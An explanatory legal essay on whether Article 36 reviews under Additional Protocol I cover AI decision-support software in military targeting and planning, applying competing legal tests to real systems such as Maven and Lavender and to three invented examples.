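# Should legal weapons reviews cover AI decision-support systems in military command?

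## What a weapons review is and what a decision-support system does

An Article 36 review is a state's own legal check of a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The article is part of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The Protocol belongs to international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, which governs how the parties to a war may fight. An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to describe a situation, predict events or recommend actions to a human who decides. Armed forces now use such systems to find targets, compare operational plans and route supplies. The software applies no force itself, and states and lawyers have not settled whether it needs a review.

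### How a state reviews a weapon

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol. Each must check every "new weapon, means or method of warfare" against the Protocol and all other international law that binds that state, to find out if using it would be illegal, either always or only in some situations. Roughly, a weapon does the harm, a means is (on the wider reading) any equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack, and a method is how a force uses either. Buchan (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that the drafters defined none of these words. Much of the later disagreement stems from this lack of definitions. Unusually for a rule of IHL, the duty applies in peacetime as well as in war.

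The treaty does not set out a procedure for weapons reviews. In 2006, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes IHL, published a guide to conducting them. Buchan, writing twenty years later, relies on it at nearly every step.

The study, development, acquisition or adoption of an item triggers a review. On the ICRC's reading, a state that makes its own weapons should review them at the design stage, again while engineers build and test prototypes, and always before it signs a production contract. A state that buys weapons should finish its review before it signs the purchase agreement, and it may not rely on the opinion of the seller or another government. The office in charge of the purchase sends the matter to the reviewers, though the ICRC would also let reviewers start a review on their own initiative. An early review can be light. Buchan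 expects a closer review once an idea moves from study into development, and perhaps a shorter one at adoption if the item passed before. One reason to start early is that procurement takes years, and a state that discovers only at the end that an item is illegal has paid for something it cannot use.

Each state reviews its own weapons. Some states have a standing committee, usually under the defence ministry, but a state may also convene one for a particular review or assign the review to a single official. Buchan accepts that even a commander in the field could do it with a military lawyer's help, but doubts that they would know enough to review a complex AI system. The reviewer must know IHL and other areas of law, and must understand the item well enough to interpret its test results. In practice, this requires help from engineers, doctors and environmental scientists, and sometimes the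 manufacturer's staff.

The ICRC says reviewers should have a full technical description of the weapon, its intended use and type of target, and an account of how it destroys or injures. They should also have data on the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, its failure rate, the area the weapon covers, and whether its effects stay on the target. The ICRC also lists the expected wounds, the likely death rate and the damage to the natural environment. Buchan's list also includes computer modelling and a record of how developers trained the system. If this information is insufficient, reviewers should have the power to demand more and to order tests.

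Much of that file will be blank for planning software, because a program that ranks plans causes no wounds and has no blast radius. It does have an intended use and an error rate, and a review of its advice would have to start from those.

Once the file is complete, the reviewer first looks for a specific rule that bans or restricts the item, such as the rules on poison and on blinding lasers. If there is none, the general rules apply, including distinction (attacking only military targets), proportionality (not causing civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage) and precautions (taking feasible care before and during an attack). Commanders normally apply these rules case by case, so the reviewer asks whether troops could obey them with this item in the conditions they will probably face. The reviewer judges the item by its normal or expected use. A state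 need not anticipate every misuse, because soldiers can misuse almost anything.

A reviewer can find an item lawful, unlawful, or lawful under certain conditions. If it is lawful, the purchase goes ahead. If it is unlawful, the ICRC holds that the state is legally required to stop developing or buying it. Australia's standard wording for a conditional approval is "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations". Buchan gives the example of a driverless vehicle that carries a machine gun and picks its own targets. Suppose tests show that it distinguishes combatants from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can then give commanders a checklist that limits the vehicle to the conditions in which it works. Such limits belong in the operating procedures or in the rules of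 engagement, the orders on when troops may use force. The reviewer can also withhold approval until the maker changes the design.

For advisory software, the conditional finding seems the most likely of the three. It is hard to think of a treaty rule that bans ranked lists themselves, but some ways of relying on them would break the law.

States tend to classify their weapons reviews, so outsiders seldom see them. Other parties to the Protocol may ask about a state's procedure, but no state has to publish its findings. According to a 2019 count that Buchan cites, fewer than twenty countries are publicly known to conduct reviews.

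### What decision-support software does

Armed forces have used rule-based decision-support software for decades, according to *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024). For example, a staff officer enters an aircraft's fuel and speed, and the program returns its range. The same inputs always give the same answer, which a reviewer could check by hand. Newer AI systems extract patterns from large bodies of data, and often nobody can trace how a given input led to a given output, so reviewers need to test them.

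Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sort the work of these systems into three functions:

- **Describe:** the software filters information and flags what seems relevant, for instance by marking vehicles in drone video.
- **Predict:** it forecasts what may happen, such as where enemy troops will move.
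- **Recommend:** it proposes an action, either by nominating a target or by putting forward a course of action, which is one of the alternative plans that a military staff lays before a commander.

A system may perform one or all of these functions. Their order matters for the law because each successive function leaves the human slightly less to work out. An officer who sees a marked vehicle still has to decide what it is doing and whether it matters, whereas one who receives a recommendation to destroy it already has a conclusion and must find reasons to reject it. Description can also steer a decision, since officers rarely ask about a vehicle that the software did not mark.

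The Maven Smart System, which American forces use widely, has several of these functions on one screen. Its computer-vision models find possible targets in live satellite or drone video and draw a yellow box around each, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The user picks one, sees which aircraft or guns are near enough to strike it, and compares them by measures such as the time each would need. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a team of 20 in one US Army corps used Maven in 2022 to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the Iraq war of 2003. This comparison measures labour, not whether the smaller team chose its targets as well. By early 2026 every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs American operations in a region or for a function such as transport) had licences for Maven.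 NATO announced in August 2026 that its own version was fully operational, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026).

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco use a broader definition than Blanchard and Bruun. On their account, a decision-support system takes in data, generates insights for each user, lets users build their own displays, shares its knowledge base, automates steps in carrying out a decision, and connects directly to other military systems. The last two functions go beyond advice. Once a human approves a target, for example, Maven sends the target data and the order to fire to the artillery unit. A product sold as decision support can therefore both give advice and carry out the decision, and a reviewer would have to say which function is under review. The hard legal question concerns the advice alone, which has no effect until a person acts.

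Nadibaidze and colleagues also distrust the word "support" because it presupposes that the software helps. The software may instead weaken the user's judgement. The term is standard and has no good substitute, but using it does not imply that the software has been found to help.

### The targeting cycle, and the contrast with autonomous weapons

The targeting cycle is the series of steps from setting aims, through choosing and attacking targets, to assessing the result. Different armed forces divide the cycle in different ways. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published doctrines into four phases, and most of their examples of decision support fit into these phases as follows.

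| Phase | What the software can contribute | Main function |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Setting aims | Wargames that try out possible campaigns | Predict |
| 2. Choosing targets and the means to attack them | Lists of people or buildings; a choice of munition; estimates of civilian harm | Recommend, predict |
| 3. Carrying out the attack | An alert that a target has reached a certain place; a suggestion of which weapon is available | Describe, recommend |
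| 4. Assessing the result | Estimates of the damage done | Describe |

In practice the phases overlap and loop back. Force is used only in phase 3, but the decision to use it may begin in phase 1 or 2, among people who work in a different building and never see the strike.

An autonomous weapon works in phase 3 alone. Once somebody activates it, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. People define a target profile in advance, and the weapon compares its sensor data with that profile. If it mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it. When a decision-support system makes the same mistake, nobody is harmed until a human believes the output and acts on it. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists both kinds of system among the applications that pose significant risks, and for decision support the concerns include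 human over-reliance on the system's output.

The contrast between a decision-support system and an autonomous weapon depends on a person actually making the decision. It weakens with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and when a faster pace leaves less time to check. Blanchard and Bruun warn that an operator who passively approves whatever appears on the screen has in effect turned the system into an autonomous weapon.

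Whether a system advises or acts can depend on its settings and its crew's orders, which a reviewer will not find in the technical description. The American Patriot air-defence missile system, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target itself. The radar and missile are the same in both modes.

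The legal difference between an autonomous weapon and a decision-support system is large, at least formally. An autonomous weapon is a weapon, and Blanchard and Bruun treat it as plainly subject to Article 36, but they find it much less clear how far the article covers decision-support systems.

### Targeting tools and planning tools

Public debate has mostly been about tools that suggest targets. Gospel and Lavender, which Israeli forces have used in Gaza, are the best known. According to the press accounts Buchan relies on, Lavender marks people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and Gospel marks buildings and other structures. Human analysts vet the suggestions, and senior intelligence officers decide. There are few steps between such a tool's output and an attack.

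A planning tool in a headquarters takes the commander's aim and the available forces, drafts several courses of action, and compares them. Each plan sets out which units go where, in what order and for what purpose. It may name no targets, but it can still matter more than any single target list. If the commander picks a plan that opens with a large air campaign rather than a blockade, the staff will need hundreds of targets within days.

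The US Army Research Laboratory's COA-GPT is a current example ("COA" stands for course of action). Officers tell the software what they want, partly by drawing on a shared map, and it generates plans for them to compare. The laboratory hopes to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. In July 2026 it took COA-GPT to Fort Irwin in California for an exercise that the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes as the Army's largest experiment. COA-GPT is still a testbed, and the Army's announcement gives no measure of how good the plans are. The announcement leaves several questions for later research, including which skills planners will need and how the software changes the staff's responsibilities.

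Thunderforge is closer to operational use. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, announced it in March 2025 for the American commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that it combines large language models with simulations and with wargames in which software agents play out a plan, so planners can see the advantages and risks of each course of action. The unit justified the project by saying that joint planning takes a lot of time and people, because staff must digest information from many sources before writing anything down.

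Other countries are building such planners too. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), who propose their own design in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, concede that secrecy makes it difficult to judge how mature any of them is. In June 2025 Blanchard and Bruun thought that AI support for phase 1, setting aims, was probably still more aspiration than fact. The American programmes suggest that this is changing, but the public evidence consists of announcements and exercises, almost all of it from the people who run the programmes.

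Some products span both categories. Agent Network, a set of AI agents that the Pentagon unveiled on 25 June 2026, is meant for both operational planning and "predictive targeting", according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. The Pentagon says the network will give commanders options "within seconds" and "does not autonomously select or strike targets". If so, Agent Network is not an autonomous weapon, but the options it produces may still need a legal check.

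### Three invented systems

Real systems are secret, and their makers keep changing them and bundling functions together. Three invented ones, with fixed properties, make better test cases.

The *target nominator* takes in drone video, phone records and intercepted messages. Each morning it lists people and buildings to attack, with a score for how likely each is to be a military target and a summary of the evidence. An analyst keeps or deletes each entry, and an officer authorises any strike. The software is not connected to a weapon. It is used in phase 2 of the targeting cycle, and the real systems most like it are Gospel and Lavender.

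The *course-of-action planner* serves a joint headquarters, which commands land, sea and air forces. It reads the commander's aim and the positions of both sides, drafts half a dozen plans, predicts how long each would take, what losses it would bring and how the enemy would respond, and ranks them. The plans range from holding the present line to striking across a border. The commander may take the top plan, a lower one or none. The planner is used in phase 1, and its output shapes everything the staff does in phase 2. It is modelled on COA-GPT and Thunderforge.

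The *supply forecaster* predicts how much ammunition, fuel and spare parts each unit will use over the next 72 hours, and suggests deliveries. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose a similar tool for artillery ammunition. Staffs now rely on unit reports, which have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. The proposed tool would take planned targets directly from Maven, keep a draft ammunition order up to date, and plan delivery routes.

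The forecaster can affect an attack, although it looks the furthest of the three from one and most people would at first want to exempt it. It uses the target list, and an error in its forecast could leave a battery with only its less accurate shells when it has to fire near a town. Supply advice also informs war plans. General Randall Reed, who heads US Transportation Command, said in DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026) that AI lets the command send transport options to Strategic Command sooner, so that Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear arsenal, can work out its own options faster.

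None of these three systems can hurt anyone unless a person acts on its output. If the duty in Article 36 covers software that only gives advice, a state must review the software before fielding it, and may have to restrict it or give it up. If the duty does not cover it, the state may field the software without an Article 36 review, and the IHL rules on attack apply only when somebody plans or carries out an attack based on the advice. The answer may differ among the three systems. A lawyer could argue that the duty covers the target nominator but not the supply forecaster, and would then have to explain whether it covers the course-of-action planner, and why.

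## Whether advisory software is a weapon, a means or a method of warfare

A state must review advisory software under Article 36 only if it is a weapon, means or method of warfare. The Protocol defines none of these terms, so several lawyers have proposed tests for them. The target nominator passes most of the tests, the course-of-action planner passes some, and the supply forecaster passes few.

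### How to read a term that a treaty leaves undefined

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, an interpreter begins with the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter also considers how the parties have since applied the treaty, if their practice shows that they agree on what it means. Finally, the interpreter can use the negotiating records to confirm a reading, or to help clarify the meaning if the earlier steps leave it obscure.

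In everyday English, a weapon is a thing made to hurt people or break objects. "Means of warfare" and "method of warfare" have no such settled core meaning. The first could cover every truck and telephone an army uses, and the second any way of fighting. Lawyers normally presume that each word in a list adds something, so "means" should cover at least some things that are not weapons.

The context of these terms gives mixed guidance on their meaning. The heading of Article 36, "New weapons", favours a narrow reading, but the article's text also covers "means" and "method" of warfare. Article 49 of the Protocol defines "attacks", which helps to interpret "weapon". Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher with the Asser Institute writing for an ICRC blog in 2022, found nothing elsewhere in the Protocol, including its preamble, that clarifies "means" or "method".

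The treaty's purpose favours a wide reading. McClelland (2003) explains in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36* that earlier law either limited how soldiers could use weapons or banned particular types. A state could get round the limits by developing a weapon with new capabilities, and round a ban by describing its weapon so that it fell outside the ban's definition. A duty on each state to check what it was developing would make both kinds of evasion harder. Klonowska adds that the drafters deliberately left the terms open so that no state could escape the duty by inventing a new kind of tool. But purpose alone cannot settle what the terms cover. Nearly everything an army buys helps it to fight, and an article meant to cover all of it would not have needed the words "weapon, means or method".

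The term "means of warfare" may cover software that ranks battle plans, even though the drafters of Additional Protocol I in 1977 were not thinking of such software. In 2009 the International Court of Justice held that the word *comercio* in an 1858 treaty between Costa Rica and Nicaragua covered tourism. It reasoned that states which put a general term into a treaty of unlimited duration normally accept that the term's meaning may change. "Means of warfare" looks like a general term of this kind.

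Later state practice could settle the matter if it showed agreement, but so far it does not, and the little that exists is mostly secret. Some lawyers accept the practice of a few parties as long as the others have not objected, but a state cannot easily object to a review it has never seen. The Netherlands and Switzerland, which both conduct reviews, told a UN expert group on autonomous weapons in 2017 that what counts as "means" apart from weapons "is up for debate" (quoted in Klonowska). In 2025 Blanchard and Bruun found that states and experts had still not dealt systematically with how the article applies to decision-support systems. Every test discussed below is therefore a proposal or one state's own definition. A court might adopt one, but none binds a state that has not accepted it.

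### Weapons and weapon systems

Lawyers mostly define a weapon by what it can do. Buchan reports wide agreement that a weapon is an instrument for conducting "attacks", which Article 49 defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Violence here includes killing or injuring people and capturing, destroying or neutralising objects.

A weapon need not be physical. Buchan lists Austria, France, Germany, Japan and New Zealand among the states that also count some virtual harm as an attack, such as stopping a network from working or deleting its data. For those states, a program that disables an enemy's air-defence network can be a weapon. The three invented systems are not weapons, because they have no effect until a person acts on their output.

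Software can also fall under the article as part of a weapon system, since many states review whole systems. The 2017 Dutch and Swiss paper applies this to items that are an "integral element" of the weapon. If a state acquires and installs a targeting sensor as part of a missile system, the sensor "does need to be considered when reviewing that missile system", according to the passage Buchan quotes.

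Buchan applies the test to Iron Dome, Israel's air-defence system. Iron Dome detects an incoming projectile, predicts whether it will land in a populated area, and calculates when it could be intercepted safely, given the falling debris. It then decides to engage, and corrects the interceptor's course in flight. Buchan treats all these functions as part of one weapon system because nothing interrupts the sequence between identifying the target and engaging it.

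A human decision between the software and the shot does not necessarily take the software out of the weapon system. A tank gunner looks through a thermal sight and decides on every shot, but a reviewer would hardly assess the gun without the sight. The sight, like Iron Dome's software, serves one particular weapon. The target nominator is not tied to one weapon, because its list goes to a staff that may send an aircraft, a gun battery or a raiding party, or may do nothing.

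This could change if engineers linked the target nominator to a rocket launcher. A reviewer would then have good reason to treat the two as one system, even though a person still had to press the button. Blanchard and Bruun describe experimental programmes that make this kind of link, connecting decision-support software to real-time fire control so that the software cues a weapon automatically for its human user.

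Some definitions of a weapon are much narrower. In the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) collected the terms that nine countries use, mostly from the authorities themselves. The US Army's 1979 regulation, which they record as the current text, limits a weapon system to components "having a direct injuring or damaging effect". Read literally, this would exclude even a missile's sensor, because the warhead causes the injury. The definition of a weapon matters most to the United States, which has not joined the Protocol and whose review policy covers weapons and weapon systems but not means of warfare as such. Buchan calls the question "rather academic" for other states, because software that is not part of a weapon may still be a means of warfare.

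### Means of warfare

Lawyers long tended to treat "means" as another word for weapons. The definition that Buchan and Klonowska now rely on comes from McClelland, who wrote it while reviewing all land equipment for the British armed forces. It covers equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force". McClelland's example is a mine-clearance vehicle, which does not attack anyone but opens the way for troops who will.

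Klonowska presents this as a definition of "means" alone and credits McClelland with helping to separate the two terms. But McClelland wrote that "means" and "methods" can "be read together", and offered the phrase as a description of both. The difference seldom affects whether Article 36 covers a piece of equipment, but it shows how recent and informal the separate category of "means" is. The category rests largely on one officer's article, which later authors have read as drawing a stricter distinction than it does.

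McClelland's article also discusses military communications systems, which by 2003 could already collate and analyse information as well as pass it on. McClelland would review a system that analyses target data and then provides "a target solution or profile", because it forms an integral part of the targeting decision. McClelland would not review one that only passes data along, or maps where military units are "without altering the nature or content of the data".

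The target nominator is on the reviewable side of that line. Even software that only describes may be close to it. A yellow box around a vehicle in a drone video is a small addition, but it gives the viewer information that the raw video did not. McClelland did not say whether software is reviewable if it transforms its data thoroughly but produces no target solution, as the course-of-action planner does.

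The main difficulty is the word "direct". If a vehicle that clears mines has a direct impact on the ability to attack, a fuel truck arguably does too, since tanks cannot attack without fuel. McClelland did not distinguish between them. One could distinguish them by timing, since the mine-clearance vehicle works alongside the attacking troops and the truck finishes its job before they start. By that test, a target list would resemble the fuel truck, because it also exists before the attack.

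Germany's definition also uses the word "directly" but is otherwise broader than McClelland's. Boulanin and Verbruggen's compendium gives the German definition of a means of warfare as an object that is not a weapon but "directly influences offensive or defensive capabilities". Planning software that only recommended holding the present line would be more likely to qualify under this definition than under McClelland's.

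SIPRI's *Article 36 Reviews* (2017), also by Boulanin and Verbruggen, contains a test for information systems. A surveillance system needs a review if it "collects and processes information used in the targeting process". This test avoids the argument about directness, since a reviewer only has to find out where the information goes. But it raises the question of where targeting begins. In the four-phase cycle that Blanchard and Bruun use, targeting starts with setting aims, so the planner processes targeting information from its first run. A lawyer who thinks targeting starts when somebody picks a target would exclude the planner from review.

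Buchan combines McClelland's definition with this test and applies them to three systems that Israel has used in Gaza. Lavender marks people, Gospel marks buildings, and Where's Daddy? tracks people whom Lavender has marked until they reach their homes. Human operators then decide whether and when to attack, but Buchan still concludes that all three systems are means of warfare, because they help people identify enemy forces and structures and so have a direct impact on Israel's offensive capability. Israel has not joined the Protocol, so Article 36 does not bind it, but a party that bought similar software would face the same question.

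On Buchan's account, software that maps battlefield terrain, or that ships and aircraft use to navigate, is not a means of warfare. This is sensible as a rule about normal use, but it cannot be a rule about types of software, because a terrain model processes information for targeting when an artillery staff uses it to work out which side of a hill its shells can reach. A reviewer would have to go by the use that the armed forces intend. Intended use also matters for Where's Daddy?, which would otherwise be just a location tracker. Its users want to know when a marked person is at home, so its output bears on who else is likely to be in the building when the bomb arrives.

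The Gaza systems are hard to classify mainly because of how people use them. According to Blanchard and Bruun, Gospel is reportedly part of a process that moves quickly from recommendation to attack, although a human keeps formal authority to strike. By Buchan's reasoning, Gospel is a means of warfare whether an analyst spends an hour or twenty seconds on each building. If the analysts stop checking altogether, Blanchard and Bruun's warning about passive approval applies, and Gospel and the aircraft together may be better described as an autonomous weapon, a change of legal category that requires no change to the software.

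### Methods of warfare

A method of warfare is a way of fighting. Software can shape a method or form part of one, but it is odd to call a program itself a method. How much advisory software the term covers depends on how broadly a state defines it.

On the narrow reading, which Buchan takes from the Dutch and Swiss paper, a method is the "structural" use of a weapon or means, not the tactics, techniques and procedures of troops on the battlefield. Buchan's examples are high-altitude bombing, flooding an enemy's network with traffic until it fails, and attacking with swarms of AI-enabled drones. McClelland also excludes tactics, which commanders adapt to circumstances, and rules of engagement, which a reviewer cannot anticipate because they belong to a particular operation.

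The Dutch authorities, in their answers to Boulanin and Verbruggen, distinguish ad hoc command decisions from doctrine meant to last. The unit's military lawyer advises on ad hoc decisions, and a formal review by a ministry committee would be impractical during an operation. Lasting doctrine is more likely to face legal scrutiny. This distinction helps clarify the word "structural" by treating a method as something an armed force intends to do repeatedly.

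Other states use wider definitions. Germany defines a method as "a plan, concept or doctrine for a military modus operandi" intended to support military operations or impair an adversary's. Belgium takes the term to mean the tactics and techniques for fighting an enemy, which Buchan and McClelland exclude. Lawyers also attribute to Britain a reading that includes military doctrine, citing the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK weapon reviews* (2016). The ministry notes there that states with the same obligation interpret it differently.

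Norway's rules are the closest to the present subject. In Boulanin and Verbruggen's summary, they require that "systems that support the operative planning processes" undergo an assessment under international law. That wording would almost certainly cover the course-of-action planner. It appears in a passage on how methods and means arise from planning guidelines and rules of engagement, so Norway seems to hold that methods take shape during planning. An assessment under international law could, however, be less than a full Article 36 review.

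The German definition applies to the plan, not to the software that drafted it, so the planner is not covered merely because it writes plans. If every plan were a method, reviewers would have to assess half a dozen new ones each time the staff ran the program, as well as the plans that officers wrote by hand. The phrase "modus operandi" also suggests something more lasting than a single operation.

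A better argument is that planning *with* the software is the method of warfare. Suppose an army's doctrine requires every headquarters to start from the planner's ranking and to give written reasons for departing from it. This lasting way of running operations fits the German definition fairly well, but it does not fit the narrow reading because it does not prescribe how troops use a weapon. The target nominator fits the narrow reading better, because a standing practice of bombing from machine-made lists is arguably a structural use of aircraft.

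The article could also apply more simply, because a recommended plan may itself contain a new method of warfare, such as an opening attack by thousands of drones that choose their own targets. The state would then have to review that method, whether it came from a staff officer or a program.

### The ICRC's classification

The ICRC uses the terms "means" and "method" differently again. According to Blanchard and Bruun, it regards AI tools built into weapon platforms as means, and tools that influence how forces use weapons as methods. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 11 April 2025, supports this summary and presents both kinds of tool as subject to the review duty, citing Article 36.

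These labels differ from those other lawyers use. Most would call a built-in component part of the weapon. Buchan counts Lavender as a means, but it would be a method under the ICRC's scheme. A state that reviews weapons, means and methods would review the system under any of these labels. The label may still affect what the reviewer examines, because a method includes the people who carry it out. The ICRC wants reviews of decision-support systems to consider how users tend to behave, including automation bias, which fits more naturally in a review of a way of working than in a review of equipment.

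The submission is less clear about how far the duty extends. Immediately after the sentence on means and methods, the ICRC writes that states "should also" review AI systems in military decision-making where these "affect the employment of weapon systems". Such systems are hard to distinguish from tools that influence how forces use weapons, which the previous sentence put under the legal requirement. The ICRC may mean "should" as a softer word for the same duty or as a recommendation.

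The ICRC takes a more careful position in an annex on decision-support systems. It writes that states "must" review such a system if it is part of a weapon system, or part of the process by which armed forces are meant or expected to use one. For all other systems involved in decisions to use force or to detain people, states "should consider" a review, "at a minimum as a matter of policy or good practice". The ICRC therefore does not claim that existing law requires a review of every tool that informs a decision to use force. Governments give weight to the ICRC's view but are not bound by it.

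The target nominator comes under "must", since its lists are part of the process by which a force expects to use its guns and aircraft. The planner comes at least under "should consider", because choosing a plan of attack is a decision to use force. It comes under "must" only if the process of using a weapon includes choosing the campaign. In the same annex, the ICRC listed advice on military strategy and supply chains among the possible uses of decision support, but did not say which category such advice belongs in.

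### Klonowska's four criteria

Klonowska's complaint is that states and scholars habitually call the Article 36 procedure a "weapons review", as if the treaty mentioned nothing else. She would have them review "technologies of warfare" instead. The ICRC uses this phrase too, and she thinks it better suited to software that is far from the battlefield and still contributes to the fighting. To keep the category from swallowing everything, she proposes four criteria, and an item needs a review if it meets them all:

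1. It risks a breach of international law, either because a rule forbids it outright or because its intended use could violate one.
2. It is integral to military decision-making and operations. It forms part of critical decisions, such as those on targets, in a chain of effects that ends in injury or damage.
3. It gives decision-makers actionable information. It interprets, translates or filters data, as target-recognition software does and a plain video feed does not.
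4. The armed forces intend to use it in the conduct of hostilities, in support of critical military decisions.

The first criterion is close to circular, because the review is supposed to find out whether an item could lead to a breach. Klonowska also explains the criterion inconsistently. In her summary, an item needs a review only if it risks non-compliance, but in her step-by-step account, even an item that can comply fully goes on to the second criterion. In practice, the first criterion will exclude very little, since almost any software that informs an attack could contribute to an unlawful one.

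The second criterion matters more. Klonowska's example is face-recognition software that misidentifies certain women, so that a small percentage of the targets it suggests are wrong. An armed force might run the software alongside its operations to improve the software's accuracy. If the software became an integral part of deciding whom to attack, its errors could lead to unlawful attacks. Under this criterion the software must be integral to a decision, whereas the Dutch and Swiss ask whether it is integral to a weapon. The target nominator is part of how the staff decides, though it is not a component of any weapon.

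Klonowska adds that software can become integral through habit, as its users lose the skill to work without it or stop questioning it. This is plausible but hard to apply under Article 36, because the duty to review begins at the study stage, before anyone has formed such habits, and a reviewer would have to predict them. A state that expected its officers to rely little on the planner could skip the review and later find that it should have held one.

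Klonowska cites cyber operations as a precedent. Rule 110 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a restatement of the law by international experts, calls for legal review of cyber means of warfare, and she reports that many states have followed it. The review covers tools that turn collected information into active disruption, but not passive spying. She concludes that the meaning of Article 36 has already grown to include items that cause harm indirectly, through a chain of effects.

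This is good evidence that a reviewable item need not look like a weapon, but weaker evidence that advisory software is reviewable. Once somebody launches a malicious program, it acts on the enemy's machines without anyone else having to be persuaded, however long the chain of effects. The target nominator's effects depend on a person who may reject its recommendation. Also, under the Vienna Convention, practice with cyber tools shows agreement only about cyber tools. The statement that "means" was still "up for debate" came in 2017, the year the new Tallinn Manual appeared.

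### The three systems under every test

The table applies each test to the three invented systems. The entries are judgements, and a lawyer could contest several of them.

| Test | Target nominator | Course-of-action planner | Supply forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon: an instrument for attacks | No | No | No |
| Weapon system: an integral element of a weapon | No, unless connected to one | No | No |
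| Means: direct impact on offensive capability | Yes | Unclear | Probably not |
| Means: processes information used in targeting | Yes | Yes, if targeting begins with setting aims | Only if officers use its forecasts to choose weapons |
| Method, narrow: structural use of a weapon or means | Arguably, as part of a standing practice | No | No |
| Method, wide: a plan, concept or doctrine | Yes, if doctrine prescribes its use | Yes, if doctrine prescribes its use | Possibly, on the same condition |
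| Norway: systems that support operative planning | Probably | Yes | Possibly |
| ICRC: states "must" review | Yes | Unclear | Probably not |
| ICRC: states "should consider" reviewing | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Klonowska: all four criteria | Yes | Probably | Probably not |

Once a state accepts that "means" covers more than weapons, the target nominator is easy to classify as a means, because it processes information about particular people and buildings and officers use the result to attack them. A state that denies that it is a means must argue either that "means" is a synonym for "weapon", which makes the word redundant, or that a human decision always breaks the connection between the software and the attack. The second argument is hard to reconcile with McClelland's mine-clearance vehicle, which also has no effect on the enemy until soldiers decide to drive through the gap.

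The supply forecaster gives actionable information, but it fails Klonowska's criteria because it is not integral to a critical decision. It advises on quantities and routes, and no one consults it to decide whether or whom to attack. Its use of AI has little bearing on this result. However, if the officers who match munitions to targets rely on the forecast to see which shells a battery will have on a given day, the forecast becomes information that they use in targeting. A reviewer could examine that one connection without reviewing the rest of the logistics software.

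The tests give different results for the planner because McClelland's test measures how close an item is to an attack, while Klonowska's criteria and the ICRC's recommendation give more weight to how much the item influences decisions about force. The target nominator is close to the attack and influential, and the forecaster is, on the whole, neither. The planner is far from any attack but may have more influence than the other two together.

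Suppose advisory software ranks an air campaign first and a naval blockade fourth, and the commander chooses the air campaign. Over the next week, officers choose 300 targets, analysts vet each one, lawyers advise, and somebody authorises every strike. A lawyer who counts the human decisions between the software and the bombs will find several for each target and conclude that the software's impact was not direct. Another lawyer might ask how many of the 300 strikes would have taken place if the software had ranked the blockade first. Perhaps none would have, and this lawyer will find it strange to review software that suggests individual targets but not the software that suggested the air campaign.

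The wording of Article 36 can be read to include or exclude advisory software. McClelland and Germany use the word "direct", which does not appear in the article. Without that word, the ordinary meaning of "means of warfare" is wide enough to include a program that designs campaigns, and including it would serve the purpose of catching new tools before they do harm. But no agreed practice extends the duty that far, and the same reading would have covered the wargames and planning manuals of 1977, which nobody seems to have had in mind. Whether the wide reading would be good policy is a separate question.

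Whether the planner counts as a "means" of warfare also depends on how detailed its plans are. If a course of action specifies which rocket battery will strike which bridge in the first hour, it contains something much like McClelland's target solution, and that part of the planner is reviewable on almost any reading of "means". If it only sets out general steps, such as gaining control of the air and then crossing the river, it does not. A state could therefore review the module that assigns weapons to targets but exempt the module that ranks the plans, even though the ranking module recommended attacking in the first place.

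## What states review in practice

More than 170 states have accepted the duty in Article 36, but few have explained what they review, and fewer still have mentioned software that gives advice. The public evidence is mostly definitions, policy papers and statements at UN meetings. Governments rarely release the reviews themselves, so lawyers have to infer how states understand the treaty from the states' descriptions of their procedures.

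### Who has to conduct reviews

The United States and Israel have not joined Additional Protocol I, so its article on weapons reviews does not bind them as a treaty rule. It could still bind them as customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it.

That belief is hard to demonstrate when most states have joined the treaty. A party may review its weapons only because the treaty requires it, and few states remain outside the treaty whose conduct could provide better evidence. Lawyers call this the Baxter paradox, after the jurist Richard Baxter. International courts have sometimes avoided the problem by treating "very widespread and representative participation" in a treaty as evidence of custom. Buchan thinks this works best when successive treaties contain the same rule, and points out that the St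 Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small explosive projectiles, already included a duty to review.

Most parties to Additional Protocol I do not seem to conduct the reviews required by Article 36, which makes it hard to say that they regard the duty as binding on everyone. The conduct of non-parties carries particular weight here, and it does not support a customary rule either. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and has said that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel told a UN meeting in 2016 that legal reviews were "the best instrument" for ensuring that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but did not say that the law requires them. On this evidence, the case for a customary rule as broad as Article 36 is weak.

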